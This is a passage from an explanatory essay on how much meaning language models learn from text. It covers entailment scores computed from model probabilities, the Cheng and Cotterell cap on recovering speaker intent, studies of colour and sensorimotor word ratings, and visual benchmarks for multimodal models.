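Here i is the information that y gives a listener who has already heard x, and c is the effort of saying y, which is greater for longer sentences. If x entails y, then i is zero and only the effort matters. The proof assumes that all speakers behave like this, that they differ in their beliefs, and that the language model has learned the resulting probabilities perfectly.

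The test for entailment compares two ratios. One is the probability that speakers add y after x, divided by the probability that they stop after x. The other is the probability that they say y twice in a row, divided by the probability that they stop after saying it once. Repeating y never adds information, so the second ratio shows how often speakers say y when it is completely redundant. If the two ratios are equal, y is just as redundant after x, which means that x entails y. The score is the logarithm of the first ratio minus the logarithm of the second, so entailment gives 0. These probabilities are invented:

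| x, then y | Add y ÷ stop, after x | Repeat y ÷ stop, after y | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have two cats", "I have a cat" | 0.002 ÷ 0.2 = 0.01 | 0.003 ÷ 0.3 = 0.01 | 0 |
| "I have two cats", "I have a dog" | 0.01 ÷ 0.2 = 0.05 | 0.003 ÷ 0.3 = 0.01 | 1.6 |

A contradiction scores far below 0, because speakers almost never add one. According to a later correction to the proof, however, y can also score 0 if it nearly contradicts x. Such a sentence is false for most people who would say x, but very informative when it is true, and the two effects can cancel out.

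The test worked on an artificial language, with text from simulated speakers who followed the model. For English, nobody could get the probabilities by counting. By one estimate, testing pairs of ten-word sentences that way would take about 10¹⁷ training sentences. A practical test has to use a neural language model's probabilities, which are only approximately right.

### A test that worked backwards

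Merrill, Wu and colleagues computed the score for almost 600,000 pairs of English sentences already labeled for entailment. They used language models ranging from the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, to Llama 2 with 70 billion. The score separated entailed pairs from other pairs well above chance, though far from perfectly. Models that were better at predicting text generally separated them better. When the researchers followed one model through its training, its performance on three of the four main collections rose sharply after about a billion tokens.

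But entailed sentences scored higher than sentences that added something new, when they should have scored lower. They still scored higher when the researchers left out contradictions.

They also wrote simple pairs to test particular constructions, and the results varied:

| First sentence | Entailed | Not entailed | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| I saw James | I saw James or Olivia | I saw James and Olivia | as predicted |
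| At least two of the crops failed | At least one of the crops failed | At least three of the crops failed | mostly as predicted |
| Olivia saw Mia | Mia was seen | Olivia was seen | reversed |
| Liam baked Noah a cake | Liam baked a cake | Liam baked Noah | reversed |

Pairs with "all" and "some" also seemed to be reversed, but in these pairs the sentence that was not entailed was a contradiction, such as "None of the crops failed" after "All of the crops failed". The theory also gives contradictions the lowest scores, so these pairs don't count against it.

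### Why people say what already follows

The problem most likely lies in the assumption that speakers always avoid redundancy. To check it, Merrill and colleagues took six-sentence passages from books, Wikipedia, news and online reviews, and looked for cases in which the first five sentences entailed the sixth. They kept only cases that two programs both identified, and people then removed the mistakes. The share of entailed sentences ranged from 0.24 per cent in Wikipedia to 1.88 per cent in a collection of news articles. The researchers estimated that speakers of the kind the proof assumes would produce such a sentence less than once in 20,000, compared with about once in 400 in Wikipedia.

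Some of these sentences repeated a point for emphasis, as when one reviewer complained of getting a lemon in a beer, then added that it was not an orange but a lemon. Others summed up what came before, as when another reviewer spent several sentences on watery oysters, then wrote that the oysters were fairly disappointing.

People may repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. Merrill and colleagues worked out that they could cancel this effect by repeating the first sentence several times before computing the score. If fear of being misheard had caused the reversal, the new score should have pointed in the direction the theory predicted, but it was still reversed.

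They had more success with summaries and conclusions. Hearing the reasons first makes a conclusion easier to take in, so a speaker may be more willing to state it. In the model, this means that the cost of y depends on x. Let Δ(x, y) be the amount by which x lowers the cost of y. The score then becomes

(score in the original theory) + Δ(x, y) − Δ(y, y).

A sentence often helps explain the sentences it entails. If Δ(x, y) is large enough in those cases, entailed sentences will score higher than others, as they did in the experiment. The account also suggests why "or" is an exception. "I saw James" doesn't prepare a listener to hear about Olivia, so it does little to lower the cost of "I saw James or Olivia".

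The account is incomplete because it gives no way to calculate Δ for a given pair of sentences. One of its predictions is that irrelevant material in the first sentence should lower the score. This happened in the models with about 70 billion parameters, but not consistently in smaller ones. Merrill and colleagues also accept that the models' probability estimates may be wrong, in which case the reversal would not be evidence about speakers.

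A simpler explanation is that entailed sentences often reuse words from the first sentence, and language models tend to assign higher probability to words that have just appeared. This could account for part of the reversal, but it doesn't easily explain the example "Olivia saw Mia", which entails "Mia was seen" but not "Olivia was seen", even though each reuses one of the two names.

The experiment is evidence that predicting text makes a model sensitive to entailment, which is part of conventional meaning. It is weaker evidence that anyone could infer entailments from the probabilities. The researchers compared the score with labels supplied by people and found that it was reversed, so someone who had only the text and the theory would have interpreted it backwards.

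### What an utterance leaves open

Entailment holds between sentences whoever says them. The communicative intent behind a sentence can change from one occasion to the next, and Bender and Koller considered it the heart of meaning. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, asked how often any system could recover this intent from a sentence alone. They use three main symbols:

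- M is the meaning the speaker intends.
- U is the utterance, the words the speaker produces.
- C is the context, which includes everything else that speaker and listener share, such as who they are, what they can see and what they said earlier.

They measure uncertainty by entropy, written H. If the possible meanings have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, H is the sum of −p log₂ p over all of them. Two equally likely meanings give one bit of uncertainty and four give two bits. H(M|U) is the average uncertainty about the meaning once the listener knows the utterance, and it splits into two parts:

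H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U).

H(M|U,C) is the uncertainty that remains even when the listener knows the context too. I(M;C|U) is the uncertainty that the context removes.

Suppose the neighbour says "The cow is in the road" to a driver half the time and to the farmer the other half. Drivers are meant to slow down. The farmer is equally likely to be meant to fetch Daisy or to mend the fence. The three meanings have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so someone who knows only the words has 1.5 bits of uncertainty about the meaning. Learning who the listener is leaves no uncertainty if it is a driver and one bit if it is the farmer. The average, H(M|U,C), is therefore 0.5 bits, and the context contributes the other 1 bit.

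The equation is true of any language. Cheng and Cotterell also assume that H(M|U,C) is usually small because people mostly understand each other. If so, context resolves most of the uncertainty about meaning that remains after an utterance.

### From uncertainty to a cap on accuracy

Suppose a listener guesses the meaning from the words alone and is right with probability p. Someone then tells the listener whether the guess was right. This removes at most H₂(p) bits of uncertainty, where H₂(p) is the entropy of two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p. If there are N possible meanings and the guess was wrong, N − 1 remain, and choosing among them takes at most log₂(N − 1) bits. Together these amounts must cover all the uncertainty there was:

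H(M|U) ≤ H₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(N − 1).

This is Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. It caps p, because the right-hand side is close to zero when the listener is nearly always right. The cap also holds for language models. A model computes its internal states from the utterance, so they can't contain more information about the speaker's meaning than the utterance does, however much text the model has trained on.

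With five possible meanings and one bit of uncertainty remaining, the inequality becomes 1 ≤ H₂(p) + 2(1 − p). At p = 0.83, the right-hand side is 0.66 + 0.34, or 1. It is less than 1 for any higher p, so accuracy cannot exceed about 0.83.

Whether a listener can reach the cap depends on how the uncertainty is spread across the meanings. If one meaning has a probability of 0.83 and the other four share the rest equally, a listener who always picks the most likely one will reach it. But if the one bit of uncertainty comes from a tie between two meanings, no listener can do better than 0.5. The cap is therefore an upper limit, and even the best listener may fall short of it.

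The gap can be large even in a simple language. Cheng and Cotterell built six artificial languages with ten meanings each, in which some utterances had a fixed meaning and others could mean any of the ten, depending on the context. If utterances with a fixed meaning make up 60 per cent of what is said, the formula gives a cap of about 0.81. The best possible listener would correctly interpret all of those utterances and about a tenth of the rest, for a total of 0.64. Small neural networks trained on these languages stayed below the cap, as any listener must.

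### Dropped pronouns in Chinese subtitles

Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun that the listener can work out. Someone who wants chewing gum can ask, in effect, "Have chewing gum?" In *Translating Pro-Drop Languages with Reconstruction Models*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2018) found that about 26 per cent of pronouns were missing from the Chinese side of a large set of television subtitles, compared with 7 per cent in news. Such omissions caused translation programs to make errors. A neural program produced "Are you baked?" from a subtitle that praised some bread and asked whether the listener had baked it, but left out the word for "it".

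Cheng and Cotterell used these subtitles to test the cap. They selected 904,996 utterances that contained exactly one pronoun, spoken or dropped, and treated that pronoun as the meaning to recover. There were 12 possible pronouns, and speakers had dropped the pronoun in 20.3 per cent of the utterances. A simple baseline copied the pronoun if it was there and otherwise guessed "I", the most common one. It was right 85 per cent of the time.

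The researchers then tested six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, three of them trained on images as well as text. They gave each model the utterance and trained a probe to predict the pronoun from the model's internal states. No model passed the cap of about 0.94, and none did much better than the baseline. Cheng and Cotterell conclude that the utterance alone carries little information about a dropped pronoun, and suggest that viewers get this information from what they see and know of the characters.

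The overall scores understate how hard the dropped pronouns were. Copying the pronouns that were spoken gives 79.7 per cent, so the baseline must have got only about a quarter of the dropped ones right. A system at the cap would get about 70 per cent of them right.

The cap for someone who reads the whole sentence is also probably not 0.94. Cheng and Cotterell count 13 possible utterances, the 12 pronouns and the dropped pronoun, so their calculation seems to ignore the other words. Those words can help, since a question about chewing gum is more likely to be about "you" than about "I". A reader who used them could score above 0.94 without contradicting the theorem.

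Wang and colleagues had some success with such clues. Their program for restoring dropped pronouns from the Chinese alone scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed and wrong pronouns. That score isn't directly comparable with accuracy, but it suggests that the Chinese words carry more information than the probes found. The probes had little training data. Cheng and Cotterell trained them on four fifths of a sample of 50,000 utterances, and that portion would have included only about 8,000 dropped pronouns.

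The "true" pronouns in this test also contain errors, because a program inferred them by comparing the subtitles with their English translations. The program scored 93 on the same measure, so even a perfect reader would sometimes disagree with them.

### Colours described without the colours

The other test on real language used a game from *Colors in Context* (Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues, 2017). Two players see the same three patches of colour, and one describes a particular patch so that the other can click on it. Listeners chose correctly 97 per cent of the time when the colours were all very different, and 83 per cent of the time when they were all similar.

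Speakers adapted their words to the patches on the screen. They used comparatives such as "darker" in 14.2 per cent of messages when exactly one of the two other colours was close to the target, but in only 1.7 per cent when neither was. Two speakers could give the same patch different basic colour names, depending on what was next to it. Someone who reads "the darker one" without seeing the patches misses most of what the speaker meant.

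Cheng and Cotterell gave the messages to the same six models without the patches. Each probe had to predict the target's position in a three-dimensional colour space, with each dimension scaled from 0 to 1. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 0.2 of the target. The researchers calculated a cap of 0.70, and all the models stayed below it.

This cap is less secure than the one for pronouns. Fano's inequality needs a finite list of meanings, so Cheng and Cotterell picked reference colours at least 0.4 apart and assigned every colour to the nearest one. A guess within 0.2 of the target can have a different nearest reference colour, though they argued that it cannot. For example, on a single scale with reference points at 0, 0.4 and 0.8, a target of 0.19 is nearest to 0, but a guess of 0.22, only 0.03 away, is nearest to 0.4.

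The mistake can make the cap too low. Suppose all targets lie between 0.15 and 0.25, half of them on each side of 0.2, and the words don't indicate which side a target is on. That leaves one bit undetermined, and the formula gives a cap of about 0.77. But a listener who always answers 0.2 is never off by more than 0.05 and is right every time.

It is unclear whether this matters much for the real colours. The figure of 0.70 also depends on how well a classifier could predict the nearest reference colour from the messages. If the classifier missed information in the words, it made them look more ambiguous than they are, which would also lower the cap.

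### What the cap applies to

The theorem for finite lists of meanings applies to people as well as machines. A person who reads one subtitle without having seen the programme faces the same uncertainty and the same cap. Training a model on images doesn't help if the model can't see the scene when it interprets the utterance. The theorem therefore can't show that people grasp something that language models do not.

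It also has less to do with text than the paper's title suggests. Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as part of the context, although a transcript contains it. Call the written part of the context T and everything else S. The contribution of context then splits again:

I(M;C|U) = I(M;T|U) + I(M;S|U,T).

A model that reads the whole transcript can use the first part but not the second. In the bread example, the missing "it" is in the previous sentence. In the cow example, a novel might mention that the neighbour had telephoned the farmer. Writers generally supply such details because their readers can't see the scene, whereas people talking face to face don't have to.

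The experiments don't measure how large either part is. The subtitle data did not include the pictures and sound, so the researchers assumed that viewers could recover the pronouns. For the colour game, they kept only rounds in which the listener had clicked on the right patch, and some of those clicks may have been lucky guesses. Cheng and Cotterell suggest studying models with added context, and say that models larger than theirs might come closer to the caps.

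They argue that "what one cannot represent, one cannot learn". This is true of the intent behind an isolated utterance, since training cannot supply a fact about the occasion that the utterance leaves out. But a model could still learn what a sentence can be used for. It could learn, for example, that "The cow is in the road" is a warning to drivers and a request to farmers. It would be unable to tell which was meant from the sentence alone, but given the context, it could choose correctly.

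A high cap would not show that text is enough either. The theorem assumes the listener has the best possible rule for getting from words to meanings, and the researchers trained their probes on the right answers. A learner that has only text must find such a rule without those answers. In a language where every utterance had exactly one meaning, H(M|U) would be zero and the cap would be 100 per cent, but Bender and Koller's octopus would still have to find out what "coconut" meant.

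## Words for what is seen, felt and done

A model trained only on text has no direct exposure to colours, smells or movements. If such models fail to learn some words, "red", "left" and "kick" are likely to be among them. Psychologists have asked thousands of people about such words, so researchers can compare a model's answers, or its internal vectors, with those people's answers.

### Colours and directions

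In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models arrange colour words the way human vision arranges colours. They used CIELAB, which gives each colour three coordinates so that the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. For standard screen colours, red is about 61 units from orange and 176 from blue, and orange is 199 from blue. The model's arrangement agrees with this if, of the three pairs, its vectors for "red" and "orange" are the most alike and those for "orange" and "blue" are the least alike. With 18 colour words, there are 153 pairs to compare.

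Abdou and colleagues also fitted a linear mapping between the vectors and the colours, with shuffled data as a control. Both methods showed a significant match, which was closer for warm colours than cool ones. Text evidently contains clues to how colours are related. For example, people call sunsets red or orange, but hardly ever red or green.

A model could get this arrangement right and still match the names to the wrong colours. Rotating all the colours together leaves every distance unchanged, just as swapping true and false left the table for "and" intact. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a few examples could be enough for a model to match words to the right colours and directions. They showed models small grids, written as text, with a single 1 among zeros. A 1 in the top right corner went with "northeast". For colours,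 they paired names with RGB codes, the three numbers that set how much red, green and blue a screen shows. The model then had to label a new grid or code. In the harder version, the examples covered only some of the words, such as "north" and "east", and the model was tested on others, such as "south" and "west".

The models' training data might have included lists of RGB codes from the web, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the grids and colours, which changed the right answers but kept the relations between them. Someone who is wrongly told that east is north will infer that west is south. A model that uses relations should likewise handle the rotation, and fail only when the researchers assign the words at random.

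| GPT-3, first answer correct | Real | Rotated | Random | Guessing among the right kind of word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, etc., new grids | 45% | 44% | 16% | 16% |
| Compass directions, new grids | 43% | 46% | 18% | 13% |
| Left, right, etc., new words | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions, new words | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours, new words | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

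GPT-3 fits this prediction, though it was wrong more than half the time. The much smaller GPT-2 models did little better than guessing. The colour result is weaker than it looks, because the scoring accepted partial names, such as "blue" for "navy blue", and the examples included the primary colours.

The grids and codes are also text, so the experiment connected words with other symbols and involved no perception. It still suggests that a model that already has the right relations might need only a few links to the world. Harnad also thought that only some words need direct grounding.

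### Rating smells and movements

Psychologists call large collections of word ratings "norms". For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated words on scales such as how good or bad, how exciting and how easy to picture they are. For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what a word stands for with each of six senses (the sixth is sensation inside the body) and by moving each of five parts of the body.

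In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) put these questions to four models from 2023, using 4,442 words that appear in both collections. When asked how strongly they experienced a word through the senses, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how strongly "human beings" experience it. The models were therefore in effect predicting what people would say.

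People disagree about such ratings too. Xu and colleagues therefore compared each model's agreement with individual people to the agreement between one person and another. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model did worse:

| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scales not tied to a sense or movement (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
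| Movements (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why movement came last. The first is that people seldom describe it. Writers don't explain which muscles they use to kick a ball, just as they don't mention that half a table is not a table. The second is that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

### Whether pictures made the difference

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were not. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 was largest on the scales most closely related to sight, and the closeness of that relation accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement. For Gemini's improvement over PaLM, the figure was 26 per cent. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that images help, but acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect because the companies had published little about how they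 trained the models. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, which was trained only on text apart from later training on feedback, did about as well as GPT-4. Images may therefore not have been the main cause of the improvement.

Newer models strengthen this doubt. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, including five for the senses and one for "self-motion". The table shows how well some of their ratings correlated with people's, where 1 is perfect agreement:

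| | Trained on images | Senses | Self-motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | −0.16 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 8B | no | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | yes | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | yes | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | yes | 0.89 | 0.19 |

Qwen3 8B, which had no images, did far better than its sister model that had them. Within the Llama family, larger models were much better at the ratings for the senses. The 2023 finding that models are poor at these ratings therefore no longer holds for the leading models, and it did not reflect a limit on what text can teach. Models are still weak at the ratings for movement, and larger models are not reliably better at them.

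Even simple word vectors contain much of this information. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (Chen, Parti and colleagues, 2026) trained regression models to predict people's ratings from vectors derived from text. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.62 on average, and were better for sight and hearing than for taste and smell. *Words that make SENSE* (Gupta, Mintz and Thomason, 2026) did something similar for English and found the smallest errors for taste and smell.

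Both results can be right, because most words have nothing to do with taste. The average taste rating in the Chinese norms was only 0.51 out of 5, so a program that always predicts a number near zero will make small errors without having learned which words are about food.

### Listing what comes to mind

Chlapanis and colleagues also gave models a task less guided than rating questions, which name the sense or feeling they are about. In this task, taken from a German study of abstract nouns, the model sees a word and lists four things that come to mind. For "art", a person might list a painting, a feeling of awe, a favourite concert and creativity. Another language model then sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, feelings and other inner states, social matters, and associations with other words.

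Each of the 293 nouns has a profile, which is the share of answers in each category. Chlapanis and colleagues tested whether the nouns that made people think of feelings, for example, also made the model list feelings. They calculated a correlation for each of the four categories and averaged them. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.375. Two separate groups of people would score an estimated 0.97 when compared with each other. A second experiment, based on an English-language study with different categories, gave 0.37 for the best model and 0.92 for people. Models listed too many verbal associations and too few feelings, and larger models did no better. On the rating task, by contrast, the best model scored 0.76, compared with about 0.87 for people.

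Part of the gap in the listing task may come from how the answers were sorted. People disagree about where an answer belongs, and two of the researchers chose the same category for only 69 per cent of the models' answers. The estimate for people assumes that the same coders sort both groups' answers, but a different coder sorted the models' answers. When Chlapanis and colleagues used labels they had assigned by hand for three models, the average correlation changed by only about 0.01. This rules out an error specific to the program, but Chlapanis and colleagues may still have read the categories differently from the German team. Such a difference is unlikely to explain most of a gap this large.

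Their figures do not support their description of the gap as specific to abstract words. On concrete words, the models scored between 0.36 and 0.53, far below the 0.92 for people.

Training on text is not the only cause of the gap either. Models trained only to predict text came somewhat closer to people than versions trained further as assistants. An assistant that has learned to give informative answers may respond to "justice" with "fairness" and "law", where a person might mention being angry with a brother. But rewording the task did not close the gap.

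### Knowledge that a question brings out

Models may therefore encode information about feelings and sensations that doesn't appear in their answers. Chlapanis and colleagues examined two small Gemma models with a tool that breaks internal states into simpler components. Some components correlated with people's ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8 on most scales. They found such components even for the senses, where the models' own ratings were poor. When they strengthened a component linked to social matters, the share of social answers in the listing task rose by 14.7 percentage points.

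A single word in the instructions can also change what a model draws on. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave text-only Qwen3 models captions of pictures and asked them to imagine seeing, or hearing, what each caption described. For each caption, they found the ten others that the model treated as most similar. They then counted how many of the matching pictures were also among the ten that a vision model, trained only on images, treated as most similar to the original caption's picture.

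Asking the model to "see" increased the overlap. One caption read "Nasi goreng Pattaya", the name of a fried rice dish. Without the cue, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the cue, the model described rice, omelette and sauce, and the caption's nearest neighbours were other foods.

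The cue worked only after the model had written a description. Removing the sensory words from the description reduced the effect, and adding random visual words to the captions made the match worse, so the details had to suit the scene. The practical benefit was small, with the cue raising a text-only model's accuracy from 64.8 to 67.1 per cent when it answered questions about pictures from captions. The model had learned what things look like from text alone, and the cue led it to use that knowledge.

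### What a mismatch proves

People blind from birth also learn colour words. According to *Consensus Paper*, a joint review of research on abstract concepts, many know that red is closer to orange than to green and can reason about the causes of colours. But their knowledge has gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them.

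The models behaved in much the same way, giving good answers about sensations when asked and leaving them out otherwise. Nobody concludes from the sorting task that blind people don't know what "lemon" means, so the same pattern can't show that a model doesn't. But the comparison is limited, because blind people can touch, smell and taste a lemon, and they want things and talk with others to get them. Their case shows that a person can understand "yellow" without sight, but not that something with no senses at all could.

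People can also have different associations with a word and still mean the same thing by it, as a vet and a butcher do with "cow". On Mandelkern and Linzen's account of reference, associations matter even less, since people can refer to elms without being able to recognize one. A mismatch in associations is more of a problem on Piantadosi and Hill's view, where meaning lies in the relations between concepts. But a list of four properties shows only what a model produces first. A model that responds to "justice" with "law" may also have learned that injustice makes people angry, and the ratings suggest that the leading models have learned such things.

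Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a much closer match in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave Llama 3 70B descriptions of everyday objects and had it name them. With 24 examples to follow, it gave the exact word 89 per cent of the time. They then compared its internal states with people's judgments, including one set in which people had looked at three pictures and picked the odd one out. The model's states predicted the choice 52 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for older word vectors and 33 per cent for guessing. They conclude that human-like concepts can emerge from predicting language, without grounding in the real world.

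This is consistent with the poor ratings for movement. To pick the odd one out, it often helps to know what kind of thing each object is, and text is full of information about kinds. But hardly anyone writes about how much people use their torso when they experience something. Language models seem to learn the overall arrangement of concepts well from text, but particular aspects only as far as people mention them.

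These results show that a model can learn from text how words for colours, directions and smells are related, though one might have expected text to contain very little about them. They do not refute Bender and Koller, who accepted that a model could learn from text how expressions are related.

### Models that look

Leading models can now take in pictures, so researchers can also test whether the models apply words correctly to what the pictures show. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, 316 of them with pictures. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of 18 models answered between 96 and 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent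 when success required answering four versions of a question correctly four times each.

Errors of visual perception made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers from all 18 models. A language model classified the causes of the errors, and a second model agreed in 84 per cent of cases. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already got wrong, so the questions are not typical of everyday use. *HumanSightBench*, another test from November 2026, used 2,876 visual questions that people find easy and also found consistent weaknesses.

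More reasoning helped little with visual tasks. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its score for consistent answers fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on visual ones. People, unlike the model, were most accurate on visual questions and least accurate on mathematics and logic.

These models have trained on images, so their mistakes are not evidence about what text alone can teach. The mistakes are also poor evidence that the models haven't learned what the words mean. In Bender and Koller's example of the jumping dogs, nothing had connected the word "dog" with dogs. Present-day models have that connection but sometimes miscount. Of the 303 counting errors Kelly and colleagues examined, 173 were near misses, such as counts that were off by one. A model that counts five mugs where there are four has a problem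 with vision or counting, but it has learned which things in a picture people call mugs.
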